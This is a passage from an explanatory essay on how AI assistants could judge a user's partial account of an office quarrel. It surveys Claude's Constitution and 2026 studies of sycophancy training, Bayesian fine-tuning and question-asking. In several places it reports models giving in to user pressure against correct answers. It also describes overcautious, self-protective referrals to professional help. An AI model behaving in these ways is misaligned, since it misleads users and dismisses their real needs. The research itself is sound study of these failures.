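Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), relies more on judgment than on rules. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow and on whose behalf it acts, from people whose interests it should only take into account. The narrator is a principal. The colleague is in the second group, although the constitution's example is of third parties who are in the conversation, and he isn't. On this view, Claude works for the narrator and doesn't have to be neutral between her and the colleague, but it can't disregard harm to him.

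The constitution also says that Claude should consider the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A narrator who asks about a missed invitation and is told to see a therapist would have reason to feel dismissed, and she still wouldn't know who was invited.

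Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The office dispute is less clear-cut for a different reason, because the narrator may not be in crisis.

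### Can training or prompting produce this judgment?

Prompts are the easiest remedy to try, but several have backfired. Warnings about manipulation, checklists of statistical errors and instructions to count each source only once all made some models discard good advice or sound evidence. Making models use what they had already worked out was more promising, and helped several models in the patient experiment by Samanta and colleagues. An assistant could similarly list what the narrator saw, what she concluded and what she left out before replying, though the patient experiment doesn't show that this would work for quarrels.

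Training can have the same side effect as a blunt prompt. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. When a model answered correctly, they said they thought a wrong answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, they showed it a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

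Before any training, the models gave in to pressure in 17% to 74% of cases and corrected themselves after reading the note in 54% to 64%. They corrected themselves 7 to 15 points less often when the same note appeared as something the user thought. Some discount may be reasonable, because "I think" signals less authority than a reference note. But the models could also discount a narrator's good evidence just because she is the one presenting it.

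Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure, it gave in 33 points less often on a fact-checking task, but it also accepted good evidence 49 to 54 points less often. When they trained it only to accept evidence, it did so 15 points more often on a set of maths questions, but it also gave in to pressure 12 points more often.

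Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence worked better, though it still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since on questions about little-known people and things, training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure made it give in 42 points less often and accept evidence about 10 points more often.

Giving in to a user and accepting evidence seem to rely on many of the same parts of a model. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving in were also among the 50 that contributed most to accepting evidence. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that the parts that support deference to the user also matter for updating more broadly. Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviours by adjusting the models' internal activity as they answered. The number of settings that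 improved the response to evidence without making models give in more rose from five to ten out of 36, and the gains were modest.

The evidence in these tests was always correct, and Ma and colleagues note that they did not study unreliable or conflicting evidence. The office dispute consists almost entirely of such evidence. The missed invitation is neither empty pressure nor a reference note, so a model trained to sort messages into those two kinds would misclassify it.

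Another approach teaches models to weigh evidence by degrees. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then saw which one the user preferred. One version was trained to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the reasonable guesses it makes before it knows much, and another was trained on the flights the user actually preferred.

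*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two training methods using Google's Gemma 2 9B. The model trained to copy the Bayesian assistant made the same recommendation as that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The untrained model was close to the 33% expected by chance. Even the Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were fairly sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the second-best flight an average probability of 52% and the worst one 17%.

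This suggests training an assistant to judge quarrels by the probability that the evidence justified at the time, whatever the truth turned out to be. Suppose a developer instead learned which colleagues had really been plotting and rewarded the model for guessing correctly. After one missed invitation, the evidence supports about a 14% probability that the colleague was plotting, but the model would be rewarded for certainty whenever the colleague turned out to be guilty.

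Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for beliefs about the user's preferences in the models' internal activity. The model trained on correct answers held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Inserting the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into it improved its choices, but not to that model's level. Inferring a user's preferences and acting on them therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and Bayesian training improved both.

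Models may also need training in what to ask. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 70B chose its own questions in a puzzle about a hidden circuit, it picked the one with the highest expected information gain 30% of the time. When it had to learn a person's taste in films by asking about pairs of them, it did so only 0.2% of the time, and it opened with the same pair in 38% of conversations. Smaller models trained to copy its questions became very good at predicting them, but only because the questions were so repetitive. Copying a Bayesian agent's questions instead is meant to avoid this, but an agent can calculate the best question only if someone has specified how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, and for office quarrels those figures are mostly guesses.

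In the flight task, the user never hides a flight or a choice. A model trained on it learns to update on a complete record, but could still take a selective account at face value. To learn to allow for omissions, it would need practice with narrators who leave things out. A developer could simulate 30 days in an office and have one narrator report every slight, another report half of them and a third report only the worst six. The developer could then train the model towards the probability that Bayes' rule gives for each message, but would still have to decide how common each kind of narrator is among real users.
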